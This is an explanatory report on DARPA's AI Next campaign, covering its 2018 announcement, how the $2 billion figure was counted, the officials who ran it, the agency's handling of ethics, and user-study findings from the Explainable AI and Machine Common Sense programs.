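# Who launched and ran DARPA's AI Next campaign

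## What DARPA announced in September 2018 and how the $2 billion was counted

AI Next was a research campaign on artificial intelligence (AI) by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense. DARPA announced it on 7 September 2018 and valued it at about $2 billion. The campaign grouped new and existing programs under one name and aimed to develop machines that could cope with situations outside their training and explain their answers. Steven Walker, the agency's director, launched it and credited his deputy, Peter Highnam, with leading the effort.

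### DARPA and its money

DARPA dates from 1958, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). The agency says it was created because of the launch of Sputnik in 1957, and describes its mission as creating and preventing technological surprise. It has six technical offices, each under a director. At the time of AI Next, the Information Innovation Office (I2O) ran much of the AI work and the Defense Sciences Office (DSO) ran some of it. Outside teams do the research. According to Highnam's October slides (2018), 92% of DARPA's funding goes to projects, with 67% going to industry and 17% to universities.

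Each year the president asks Congress for a DARPA budget, which the agency divides into broad accounts and then into projects. In May 2019 Walker described to the Defense Writers Group (2019), a forum for defense reporters, how ideas get funded within the agency, and called DARPA "a bottom-up place". It hires program managers, officials on limited terms, who look for ideas in their research communities and ask the director and deputy director to fund them. If the funding is approved, DARPA publishes a "broad agency announcement", an open call for proposals, and selects the companies and universities that will do the work. A campaign such as AI Next is a heading for many such programs, each with its own manager and budget line. AI Next had no single account, which is one reason the $2 billion is hard to trace.

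### Three waves

DARPA explained the campaign through a short history of AI in three waves. John Launchbury, a computer scientist and the founder of the software company Galois, began presenting this history in 2015, while he was at I2O. Galois' *The Trajectory of AI* says he did so partly to put that office's research portfolio into context. Arati Prabhakar, Walker's predecessor as director, also used it. Her slides from her time as director, *Powerful But Limited*, compared how well each wave could perceive, learn, abstract and reason.

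In the first wave, engineers wrote rules for a narrow domain, and the machine reasoned over them. Tax preparation software is the standard example. Such a system does not learn and handles uncertainty badly. Prabhakar illustrated the problem with DARPA's own race for driverless vehicles across 140 miles of dirt tracks in California and Nevada. No vehicle finished in 2004. The vehicles followed their satellite waypoints accurately but missed obstacles or detected ones that were not there. Five finished in 2005, and she attributed the difference to a probabilistic algorithm that learned the terrain from sensor data.

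That algorithm belongs to the second wave, in which engineers build a statistical model and train it on large amounts of data. Prabhakar also gave Apple's voice assistant Siri as an example. The results impressed DARPA, but its press release for AI Next (DARPA, 2018) listed four weaknesses: second-wave systems need a lot of high-quality training data, do not adapt when conditions change, come with few performance guarantees, and cannot explain their results to users. Prabhakar had made a similar case using a captioning program that wrongly described a picture as a young boy holding a baseball bat, and Tay, a chatbot that internet trolls had goaded into offensive behavior.

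DARPA hoped that third-wave systems would build explanatory models of classes of things in the world and use them to reason about unfamiliar cases. In an example from Highnam's slides, a classifier identifies a Russian tank and adds that it has a rounded front fender, so the analyst gets a reason along with the label. He summarized the three waves as describe, recognize and explain. The definition of the third wave is loose, since it mostly turns the second wave's weaknesses into goals and specifies no particular technique. Highnam acknowledged this to the reporters in 2019, saying, "We don't know what the third wave is going to look like yet." A program could therefore count as third-wave research based on its goals.

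### The announcement

Walker unveiled AI Next in his closing remarks at D60, DARPA's sixtieth-anniversary symposium in National Harbor, Maryland. He complained that existing machines' training "must cover every eventuality", which he considered costly and ultimately impossible. He wanted to turn computers from specialized tools into partners in solving problems. DARPA promised several calls for new programs over the next 12 months. It also hoped to automate some Pentagon paperwork, for example by vetting someone for a security clearance in a week or accrediting a software system in a day.

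Highnam later described the campaign as having three thrusts. The first was to make current machine learning robust, so that it would keep working when inputs or conditions changed or when someone tried to fool it. He thought this second-wave technology had many successes but weak theoretical foundations, and that nobody could yet rely on it alone where safety was at stake. One line of work was self-monitoring, in which a system would keep track of the data and conditions it was trained for and warn of degraded performance when it and its sensors were moved to a different setting.

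The second thrust was to apply existing machine learning aggressively. Highnam's example was the prosthetic arm, where a machine-learned interface converts nerve signals into movement and carries signals from the arm's sensors back to the brain. The interface needs continual recalibration. The third thrust was to find out what the third wave might be, through programs on common sense and explanation.

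DARPA also divided the campaign into five technical areas, which Highnam (2019) described to a Senate subcommittee that March in *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*. "New capabilities" covered uses of AI across the agency, from spotting forged images to recognizing targets and automating paperwork. "Robust AI" dealt with failure modes, which he called poorly understood. "Adversarial AI" dealt with deliberate attacks. Small changes to an input that would never fool a person can fool a machine-learning system, and an enemy can also corrupt the training data or break into the software. "High-performance AI" covered faster, more power-efficient hardware and methods that need far less labeled data. Highnam reported that DARPA had already demonstrated analog processing of AI algorithms at 1,000 times the speed and 1,000 times the power efficiency of the best digital processors.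 "Next-generation AI" was another name for the third wave.

The areas overlap with the thrusts but don't match them one to one. For example, robust AI and adversarial AI both serve the first thrust, and high-performance AI could serve any of the three.

### What the $2 billion covered

DARPA described the sum in two ways from the first day. The press release gave "more than $2 billion" for new and existing programs, over an unspecified number of years. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*, Walker called it a "five-year, almost $2 billion plan", and the plan covered all of the agency's AI investments. DARPA had not promised to spend the whole sum on new programs, but some readers understood it that way. ASME's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency to Invest $2 Billion in Artificial Intelligence* said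 up to $2 billion would go "towards new programs". Highnam told the Senate that AI Next was "simply a continuing part" of the agency's long investment in the field.

Spread evenly over five years, $2 billion is $400 million a year, or about 12% of the $3.4 billion that the president requested for DARPA in fiscal 2019, which began three weeks after the announcement. Inside Defense reported from an agency colloquium that DARPA officials had indicated the five-year plan would be in the fiscal 2020 budget request, the first after the launch. It later reported that the request included $409 million for AI research. For fiscal 2021 the White House put the figure at $459 million, an increase of $50 million. These totals are consistent with a plan that covered all of DARPA's AI work, but are too small to include $400 million a year on top of what the agency was already spending.

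It is hard to tell how much of the money was new because there is no public baseline. The National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY2021 Budget* (2020) notes under a table that DARPA's AI figures for fiscal 2019 to 2021 are "not publicly available". Inside Defense also reported that DARPA wanted $65 million more in fiscal 2020 for its "main portfolio" of AI work. Subtracting that from $409 million would give an unconfirmed figure of $344 million for 2019.

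The subtraction is almost certainly wrong, since the two numbers seem to cover different things. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists a project called Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis, whose funding rises from $96.9 million in fiscal 2019 to a requested $161.2 million in fiscal 2020. That $64.3 million increase is very close to the reported one, but the project is only about two-fifths the size of the $409 million portfolio.

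That one project did grow, from $69.2 million in fiscal 2018 to a planned $188.9 million in fiscal 2024. The plan gave it $869 million over the five years from fiscal 2020, compared with about $484 million if it had stayed at its 2019 level. DARPA also requested $65.6 million more for the parent account in fiscal 2020 than it had planned a year earlier, citing new AI programs. The exhibit does not show whether the additional money came from a larger DARPA budget or from other work that was ending. Congress initiated some of the growth by adding $25 million to the project for fiscal 2019, which accounts for most of that year's increase.

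Figures for actual spending came later. DARPA first reported its AI research in the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2023 Budget* (2022).

| Fiscal year | DARPA's AI research | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | none published | | National Science and Technology Council |
| 2020 | $409 million | requested | Inside Defense |
| 2021 | $459 million | requested | White House |
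| 2021 | $412.0 million | actual | National Science and Technology Council |
| 2022 | $456.7 million | enacted | National Science and Technology Council |
| 2023 | $412.4 million | requested | National Science and Technology Council |

If both figures for fiscal 2021 count the same programs, which neither document confirms, DARPA spent $47 million less that year than the White House had announced. The 2020 request, the 2021 actual, the 2022 enacted sum and the 2023 request add up to $1.69 billion. A fifth year at the 2023 rate would bring the total to about $2.1 billion. This estimate is rough because it mixes requests with outcomes, but it is close to the announced $2 billion. That figure fairly describes DARPA's whole AI budget over five years, but is a poor measure of how much the campaign added to it.

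AI did not crowd out the agency's other interests either. DARPA requested $4.1 billion for fiscal 2023. C4ISRNET's *DARPA budget request seeks to bolster critical defense technologies* (2022) lists $412 million of that for AI, about a tenth, and $883 million for microelectronics.

All these totals depend on what counts as AI. Bloomberg Government's *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget* searched the budget documents for five terms and counted $506 million for DARPA, nearly a quarter more than the agency's own $409 million. Adding "autonomy" and "autonomous" to the search returned 678 activities worth more than $7.9 billion across the budget. The official series uses a stricter rule. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates research on information technology, separates "core AI", where AI is the primary emphasis, from AI work inside projects with some other emphasis.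 DARPA reported all its AI money as core and nothing under the other headings, such as cyber security and electronics. Yet Highnam had told reporters that about a third of the agency's programs were building AI, making it more robust or applying it aggressively. The official figures probably leave out much of that applied work.

### Why the program counts differ

The number of programs varied for similar reasons. At the launch, DARPA counted more than 20 programs that were trying to advance AI and more than 60 others that applied it. Together they make up the 80 AI-related programs, out of about 250, that Walker mentioned in his speech. Six months later, Highnam gave the Senate figures of more than 24 and more than 55, which is nearly the same total divided slightly differently.

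DARPA's later summary page, *AI Next*, gives a figure that doesn't match the others, "some 50", for the new and existing programs that made up the campaign. The page doesn't list them, so there is no way to tell which of the 80 the agency had left out. The fifty may include programs that began after the launch (Highnam counted ten new ones by May 2019) or some of the programs that mainly applied AI.

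According to the launch figures, about three times as many AI Next programs applied AI as tried to advance it, although Walker had put the third wave first among the campaign's aims. Most of the programs were therefore not devoted to contextual reasoning. The number of programs doesn't measure spending, however, and one large third-wave program could cost more than several small applications.

### How AI Exploration worked

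DARPA's usual programs take time to set up, and Highnam worried about a research community that was, as he put it, "on fire" and wanted to start at once. The agency responded with AI Exploration (AIE), a scheme for small feasibility studies that it had announced in July 2018 and then made a key component of AI Next.

DARPA posted each topic online, researchers sent in proposals, and the agency made its awards within about 90 days of the posting. To move that fast, it used "other transactions", agreements that are exempt from many of the government's ordinary contracting rules. Each award was worth up to $1 million. The team then had about 18 months, or up to two years in Highnam's account, to establish whether the idea was feasible. He attributed the speed to the low ceiling and short term. According to his October 2018 slides, the studies were meant to quantify risks so that full programs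 could start sooner.

The topics included how to build physics into AI systems, how electrodes near nerves can recalibrate themselves as the body forms scar tissue, and some questions in the social sciences. Highnam thought the timing would suit graduate students, who could take part in a proposal and have the money for equipment within a one- or two-year degree.

By 1 May 2019 DARPA had awarded close to $50 million in this way since September. Each award was capped at $1 million, which implies at least roughly fifty awards. The total was about an eighth of the agency's planned AI spending for a single year, so most of the money still went through the larger programs. DARPA renewed the scheme in August 2019, according to DARPA's *AI Next Campaign*, and later issued another program announcement for new topics.

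## The officials who led the campaign

Steven Walker announced AI Next and Peter Highnam led it. Office directors supervised the research, and the program managers under them designed the individual programs. Some of the best-known programs were already running when Highnam arrived, so he did not choose everything in the campaign.

### Walker and Highnam

Walker was an aerospace engineer who specialized in hypersonic flight, which is faster than five times the speed of sound. As a DARPA program manager he had started Falcon, a $500 million program with the Air Force on hypersonic vehicles and affordable space launch. He became deputy director in October 2012 and acting director when Prabhakar left in January 2017. Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, announced his appointment as director on 8 November 2017, according to DARPA (2017).

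In March 2018 he told the Defense Writers Group (2018) that DARPA had four priorities: defending US territory, deterring rivals such as China and Russia, getting better at fighting insurgents and terrorists, and following where technology was leading. AI came under the last. He talked much more about hypersonics than about AI, and wanted a national initiative and new test facilities for hypersonics. When a reporter asked which technologies the United States was falling behind in, he named biology and said that AI was not one of them, at least for the moment. In May 2019 he singled out AI and biotechnology as the two advances that excited him.

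He complained that existing AI was "very brittle" and said that, from what he had seen, it didn't take much to trick a machine-learning system.

Highnam was the computer scientist of the two, with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University. He had spent more than a decade at the oilfield company Schlumberger, where he analyzed seismic data on massively parallel computers, and had been a DARPA program manager from 1999 to 2003. He then worked in the health department before moving to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, and eventually becoming IARPA's director. His last post before returning to DARPA was head of research at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Walker named him deputy director on 8 January 2018, and DARPA (2018) listed AI first among the fields it expected him to advance. He started in February,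 according to the hearing record in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021).

The main evidence that Highnam led AI Next is Walker's statement at the launch, reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine. Both men's public appearances are consistent with this. Highnam explained the campaign to the Senate in March 2019, and when a reporter asked for an update that May, Walker answered, "I'll let Peter do this one." The decisions Highnam made alone are harder to identify, because program managers had to persuade both men to fund their ideas.

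At the Senate hearing, Highnam showed two pictures that looked like the same panda. A little digital noise added to the second had made a highly trained classifier label it a gibbon with high certainty. In another example, a small sticker on a stop sign made a system read it as a speed limit sign. "There is no semantics, there is no intelligence," he told the senators. In his written statement, he said the real breakthrough would be common sense. He explained that soldiers would soon switch off a machine that interrupted them to state the obvious, so it would need to know when to speak and what each person already knew.

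### The office directors

Brian Pierce ran I2O when the campaign began. He was a chemist by training and had come from the defense company Raytheon. He served as the office's deputy director and then its director between 2014 and 2019, according to ARLIS, the University of Maryland laboratory he joined afterwards. At a 2018 conference covered by VentureBeat, Pierce said that a classifier could identify the objects in an image but could not answer a question about them. He also wanted to train models with less data and fewer labels. He thought explanations would help by showing users a system's limits.

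Valerie Browning directed DSO, where she had been a program manager. In an interview for Defense One's *Inside DARPA's Ambitious 'AI Next' Program*, she used the same panda example as Highnam and said that AI failed in ways that humans wouldn't. Like him, she wanted systems that could warn their users of unfamiliar conditions. She considered $2 billion over five years appropriate because it let DARPA start programs at a rate researchers could keep up with. She said she respected the positions of large technology companies that were reluctant to work with the Pentagon, and that DARPA had no shortage of good ideas from others.

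Browning also described two projects in *Sneaking a Peek at DARPA's AI Colloquium*, an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. Physics of AI, one of the first AI Exploration topics, aimed to build scientific knowledge into machine learning. Browning explained that a physicist can use the laws of thermodynamics to rule out certain solutions, but AI was "not smart enough to do that yet". She expected to know within months whether the project had clear applications. The other project, AI Research Associate, was meant to give a machine enough intuition to recommend new experiments.

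William Scherlis, a software researcher from Carnegie Mellon, directed I2O from September 2019 to May 2022, according to DARPA's *Dr. William Scherlis*, so he inherited much of the office's AI work. In *AI*, a set of slides from March 2020, Scherlis described machine learning as fragile, opaque and constantly changing. He divided the office's AI work into four parts: developing core methods, applying them to military missions, engineering systems that contain AI, and evaluating those systems continuously. The slides list 14 programs. Explainable AI appears under all four headings, which suggests that the office treated explanation as a tool for nearly all its other AI work.

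Pierce and Browning talked mostly about what machines couldn't yet do, while Scherlis gave as much attention to the engineers who worked on them. He asked how they could combine AI with existing models of a domain and keep verifying a system as they updated it. He also identified where an enemy might attack a learned model, from the training data to the sensors. He left the third wave as an open question, noting that the first two had "shown their limits".

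### Why no one person chose the programs

DARPA, which Walker called "a bottom-up place", left it to program managers to propose the research in AI Next. They usually stay for three to five years and then "get booted out", as Walker put it in 2018. He thought the turnover brought in new ideas and made people more willing to take risks, because nobody would hold a failure against them for the next 20 years. He also said DARPA got very little direction from above and could start and stop its own programs.

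Some of the programs predated the campaign's launch, so its leaders did not design it from scratch. In 2017, DARPA first announced Lifelong Learning Machines, a program on systems that keep learning without forgetting what they already know. Walker was already describing Explainable AI to reporters in March 2018, a month after Highnam started. But Machine Common Sense began in October 2018, the month after the launch.

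David Gunning managed Explainable AI and Machine Common Sense in their early years. Hava Siegelmann, a computer scientist from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, did the same for Lifelong Learning Machines and for Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a program to develop defenses against attacks on machine learning. Of the officials in this account, these two had the most direct influence on the work required of researchers in the four programs.

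Other managers included Ted Senator, who joined DSO in August 2018, a month before the launch. DARPA's *Mr. Ted Senator* lists earlier terms as a program manager at both DARPA and IARPA, and he had founded the AI division of the Treasury's financial crimes network. Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root managed Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA), a program on drones that could help prevent friendly fire and civilian casualties in cities. Jennifer Roberts had managed programs in I2O since 2015 and became the office's deputy director in November 2019, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Jennifer Roberts*.

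### Changes at the top

Walker left for a job in industry 16 months after announcing the campaign. Defense News' *DARPA head resigns, moving on to industry* (2019) gave his last day as 10 January 2020. DARPA had three more directors or acting directors before the campaign's planned five years ended.

| Director | In office |
|---|---|
| Steven Walker | 8 November 2017 to 10 January 2020 |
| Peter Highnam (acting) | January to September 2020 |
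| Victoria Coleman | 24 September 2020 to January 2021 |
| Peter Highnam (acting) | January to March 2021 |
| Stefanie Tompkins | from 15 March 2021 |

DARPA's notice of Coleman's swearing-in (DARPA, 2020) wrongly dates Walker's departure to January 2019, since he was still meeting reporters as director that May. According to Highnam's biography from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, he became acting director in January 2020, which matches the news reports.

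Coleman had more direct experience of AI than Walker. She had run Atlas AI, a startup that applied deep learning to satellite and other data for development projects. But she stayed only about four months, and ExecutiveGov's *Former DARPA Head Victoria Coleman Assumes Air Force Chief Scientist Post* dates her departure to January 2021. Tompkins, a geologist and former military intelligence officer, had directed DSO and had been acting deputy director just before Highnam took that job. When she returned as director, DARPA (2021) announced that Highnam would stay on as her deputy.

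Highnam remained until October 2022, so he was either director or deputy director for the campaign's first four years, serving under three permanent directors. He probably gave AI Next more continuity than any other official.

DARPA now marks AI Next as complete but gives no closing date. If the campaign ran for five years from its announcement, it ended in September 2023, during Tompkins' term. The next permanent director, Stephen Winchell, took office on 20 May 2025, according to DARPA (2025).

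### Trust, weapons and the missing ethics panel

Highnam disliked the term "artificial intelligence". He told the Defense Writers Group in 2019 that the word "intelligence" carried too much "cultural baggage", and he preferred to talk about computing systems or AI technologies. He explained trust in ordinary engineering terms, using the example of a driver who trusts the brakes to work when starting a car. He compared using a machine-learning component in untested conditions to prescribing a drug for an unapproved use.

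He found little improvement the following year. In July 2020, nearly two years after the campaign's launch, he was in charge of it as acting director. He called training and retraining neural networks a "black art" and said there was still "no discipline of AI systems", much as he had told the Senate 16 months earlier. Breaking Defense's *DARPA Eyes More 2022 Funds To Improve AI Reliability* also reports that he would not trust his life to an autonomous system's decisions without human controllers.

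Walker's firmest public position was on weapons. In 2018 he said that Pentagon policy would not let a machine decide whether to use lethal force, and that he agreed with it. He repeated in 2019 that a human should make that decision, but left open whether the human had to be on board the vehicle. His summary of the policy made it sound stricter than it was, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and did not ban such weapons. Walker didn't think the policy held back research, but he was unsure whether rival countries had the same one.

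John Everett, then deputy director of I2O, warned in AFCEA's *DARPA to Tackle Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that a system built from many machine-learning parts might produce results that were systematically biased against some group without being catastrophically wrong. Browning raised concerns about privacy and about hackers attacking a brain-controlled prosthetic.

DARPA publicly discussed these questions at its AI Colloquium in Alexandria, Virginia, on 6 and 7 March 2019. The event was mainly technical, with 18 planned briefings for researchers and the military officials who might use their work. Walker said about two hours were spent on ethics. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, moderated a panel of Paul Scharre, Patrick Lin and Heather Roff, according to *Artificial Intelligence Colloquium* (2019), a notice from Scharre's think tank, CNAS. Walker called the session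 "one of the hits of the Colloquium" and wanted to do more.

Programs in DARPA's biological office had a standing panel on ethics, law and scientific integrity, in addition to the usual protections for human subjects. Two months after the conference discussion, Highnam said he wanted an equivalent for AI research, but acknowledged, "It's not in place yet."

Root had already begun URSA, an AI program, by forming an ethics advisory board. *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (Glass, 2019) quotes him as saying that it was the first time "we've considered this program approach", and that earlier programs might have considered ethics at the end. A program manager could thus address ethics without waiting for an agency-wide rule, but Root's board covered only his program.

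DARPA later took up the issue for all its technologies, under the heading of ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI). By spring 2024 it had appointed Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, as its first ELSI visiting scholar. Her tasks included developing a process that could inform and improve programs, according to DARPA's *Discussing ethical, legal, and societal implication considerations* (2024). Crootof (2024) wrote in a personal capacity, in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, that the agency was expanding its efforts to address such questions from the earliest stage of development.

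DARPA's *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024) describes three programs in which medical, scientific, legal and ethics experts advised program managers and research teams. The first was Safe Genes, a biology program that Walker had described to reporters in 2018. In July 2024, Tompkins said DARPA was still trying to "flesh out the recipe" for this work, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI*. Five years after Highnam's admission, the agency had a visiting scholar and was still developing a process. It is unclear whether it ever set up a standing ethics panel for AI research.

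## What four of the programs tried and found

### Explainable AI

Explainable AI (XAI) had been running for 16 months when Walker announced AI Next. DARPA called for proposals in 2016, started the work in May 2017 and scheduled it to run until May 2021, according to Gunning and Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Some accounts, including *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), date the program from 2016.

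Deep neural networks were the most accurate models of the time, but also among the hardest to understand. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) explains why with a formula for apartment rent. If the rent is 2.1 times the area plus 0.6 times the number of bedrooms plus 500, anyone can see how a larger area changes it. The pattern is much harder to spot if the formula first mixes area and bedrooms into two intermediate quantities and computes the rent from those, and a deep network can have millions of such quantities.

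DARPA wanted explanations to help the people who use AI systems, as well as the engineers who build them. The intended users included intelligence analysts deciding which of a system's recommendations to pursue and operators deciding which missions to give an autonomous vehicle.

The program supported three technical routes. In "deep explanation", researchers changed a neural network so it learned features a person could name. A team at Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so the system could list those features as its reasons for labeling something a bicycle. The second route, "interpretable models", started with methods whose structure was easier to read. The University of Texas at Dallas, for example, worked with a family of models that includes decision trees.

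The third route, "model induction", treated the original model as a black box. Researchers varied its inputs, watched its outputs and inferred a simpler model that behaved roughly the same way. Charles River Analytics, the company where Druce worked, added and removed concepts that people would recognize and built a causal model of their effects. This route works with almost any system, but the explanation's accuracy depends on how closely the simpler model matches the original.

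Eleven teams built explainable systems. A twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results. Gunning and Aha thought only experiments with people could show whether an explanation worked. The evaluation plan was to compare a system with full explanations, the same system with partial or no explanations, and a conventional system without an explanation feature. The teams were to measure whether users liked the explanations, understood the system, could predict its behavior, performed their tasks better and knew when to trust it.

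DARPA also wanted to keep the models accurate, because it saw a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. In at least one case, a method developed for explanation made a classifier more accurate. Matt Turek's DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe Guided Zoom, which compares the evidence behind a prediction with the evidence the classifier relied on in training. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird images, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These gains are modest, and they came on images of very similar classes, where Turek considered the technique particularly effective.

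### Where explanations helped people and where they did not

According to Turek, about 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies, 10,800 of them without supervision, for instance on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and were more useful when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting an explanation could make people perform worse.

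In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020), Alipour, Schulze and colleagues at SRI International and the University of California, San Diego, asked 90 people to predict whether a system would correctly answer a question about a picture. One group saw no explanations. The other five saw various kinds, such as a map of the parts of the picture the system had weighted most heavily or a short text about the relevant objects. Over more than 10,000 trials, the groups with explanations predicted the system's success more accurately, but the gain was statistically significant only when the system's answer was wrong.

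People were poor judges of which explanations helped them. Those who rated an explanation as more helpful made better predictions when the system was right but worse ones when it was wrong, so a convincing explanation could make a wrong answer seem right. Showing every kind of explanation at once helped no more than showing one. In interviews afterwards, some participants said there was too much information or that the explanations conflicted.

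One group could redraw the system's attention map and see how its answer changed. These participants were more confident than the others but less accurate on average, so confidence alone would have been a misleading measure of success.

Rutgers University's team studied a related problem, people's tendency to assume that a machine sees what they see. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, showed participants an image and asked which of two labels an AI classifier had given it. Some of them also saw four example images from the training data and a map of the pixels that had mattered most. An algorithm chose the examples by simulating a learner and estimating which set would lead it to the classifier's answer:

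P(examples | answer, image) ∝ f(answer | image, examples)

Here f is the probability that the simulated learner reaches the classifier's answer after seeing the examples. The algorithm is more likely to choose a set of examples that makes this probability higher, whether or not the classifier's answer is right.

| Participants' correct predictions | No explanation | Examples and pixel maps |
|---|---|---|
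| When the AI was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the AI was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |

The explanations made people better at spotting the AI's mistakes and somewhat worse at predicting its correct answers. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so even the group with explanations did only slightly better than chance. The experiment contained twice as many wrong answers as right ones, which favored any method that made people more suspicious of the AI. If the rates in the table held for other mixes of answers, the explanations would improve people's overall predictions only for a classifier that was wrong more than about 36% of the time. For a classifier that was right nine times out of ten, they would lower the accuracy of those predictions from about 80% to 75%. The explanations could still be worthwhile where a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm.

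Rutgers also worked with GE Healthcare on a system that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in medical images. Turek reports that radiologists could predict the algorithm's decision better than they could identify the condition. This suggests they had learned something about the algorithm, but it doesn't show that they would make better diagnoses.

### Explaining agents that play games

A system that makes a series of decisions is harder to explain, because each decision depends on the system's predictions of what will happen later. To study this problem, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues at Oregon State University built a small strategy game, described in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019). An AI agent controlled a tank and repeatedly chose which of four areas to attack. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its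 behavior according to the rewards it receives.

Such an agent estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward it expects from taking action a in situation s, and picks the action with the highest value. A single number gives no reason for the choice. The researchers therefore had the agent learn a separate estimate for each of six kinds of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort or destroying a friendly one, and add them up:

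Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

They showed these six values as bars. They also made "saliency maps", which highlighted the objects that most affected each estimate. To find those objects, they altered the scene slightly, for instance by removing a tank or turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much the estimate changed.

The 124 participants had not studied AI. They saw the bars, the maps, both or neither while they followed the agent through 14 decisions, and then described how it worked. Only those who saw both described it significantly better than those who saw neither. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent wrongly predicted large penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked enemies. But how well participants predicted the agent's next move varied widely from one decision to another, and there was no evidence that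 any group improved with practice.

In *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (2021), Dodge, Anderson and colleagues suspected that the agent was part of the problem, because it had no explicit model of the game that a person could understand. They built another agent, for a game based on StarCraft II, that predicted how play might develop and searched through the possibilities. Eleven people who saw its predictions made 48 statements about its reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from another eleven who saw an agent without such a model. The groups were small, but the difference persuaded the team to continue with agents that planned ahead.

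The team then gave people a procedure for using the explanations, adapted from the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s. Before each set of moves, participants wrote down what they thought should happen. They then watched the game, described what had happened and explained why. Participants who followed the procedure found more of the flaws in the agent's reasoning and raised fewer false alarms than those who had the same explanations without it.

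The team at Charles River Analytics, with colleagues at Brown University and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to explain the behavior of an agent that played Amidar, an Atari game in which the player paints sections of a board while avoiding enemies. The agent seemed to play skillfully, approaching an enemy and turning away at the last moment. But the explanations of its play made no sense, and after much debugging the researchers began to suspect that the problem was in the agent.

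Druce and colleagues tested the agent in games with fewer enemies, with no enemies, or with parts of the board already painted. Its score collapsed every time, even when the game should have become easier. The agent had memorized good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule for choosing new ones. They compared it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says to and has no idea what to do in any other scene. The agent's moves had no underlying reason that an explanation could have revealed.

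Training on more varied games helped. The researchers trained two algorithms on 10,000 variants of CoinRun, a game for testing generalization. One then coped with 90% of unfamiliar variants, and the other, which they had used for Amidar, coped with 80%.

The team also found that a correct explanation can be useless. Many different changes to a situation would usually have altered an agent's decision, and a user has time for only a few. For example, the flowers would have survived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but only the gardener's failure sensibly explains why they died. The researchers had no general way to automate that judgment.

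For their final study, the researchers chose a StarCraft II minigame in which a person could decide when to let an AI helper take over. An earlier version had been too complicated for someone with no AI background to understand in about an hour. The participants knew the game, but many had ideas about how its AI worked that the researchers called "impressively wrong". When given explanations, they learned when the helper would do well or badly and used this to improve their results. The team found no evidence of a significant improvement without explanations.

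Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, let users give a self-driving system written advice, so that people could correct its mistakes once they understood them. Turek reports that this improved safety and raised trust significantly more than the system's explanations alone.

Some of the software outlived the program. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024) describes how the company carried an open-source toolkit from XAI into the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a Pentagon program that develops software for testing AI. The toolkit produces saliency maps for image-recognition systems. In November 2024 Kitware announced a one-year award of $2.2 million to continue work on this toolkit and another for testing robustness. The company still described wider operational use as a goal, so the main confirmed use was in testing AI systems, where engineers have more time to study an explanation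 than soldiers would in the field.

### Machine Common Sense

Machine Common Sense began in October 2018. According to DARPA's *Machine Common Sense*, the agency considered the lack of common sense the most significant barrier between narrow AI and more general, human-like systems. In its call for proposals, also titled *Machine Common Sense*, DARPA asked for systems that could understand new situations, check whether their own actions were reasonable, communicate better with people and apply what they had learned in new domains.

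In one track, modeled on infants, researchers were to build programs that learned from experience about objects, places and agents (people and other beings that act on purpose). A young child knows that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a box, can find a way around a room and expects people to pursue goals. The *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018) lists work on how infants of two and a half months reason about hidden objects, and a study that found six-month-olds expect others to reach their goals with as little effort as possible.

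Psychologists often test such expectations by timing how long a baby looks at a scene, since babies tend to look longer at events that surprise them. Researchers can test a program in a similar way by having it rate how plausible a scene is. Highnam told the Senate that DARPA would compare the programs with milestones in child development at three levels: predicting what should happen, learning from experience and solving problems.

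*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test of this kind, in which a machine must judge whether an agent's behavior fits its earlier goals and preferences. Infants can make such judgments by the end of their first year, but deep-learning models of the time that were designed to reason about agents failed to show the same understanding. This indicates how difficult the infant track was in 2021, though the result may not hold for models built since.

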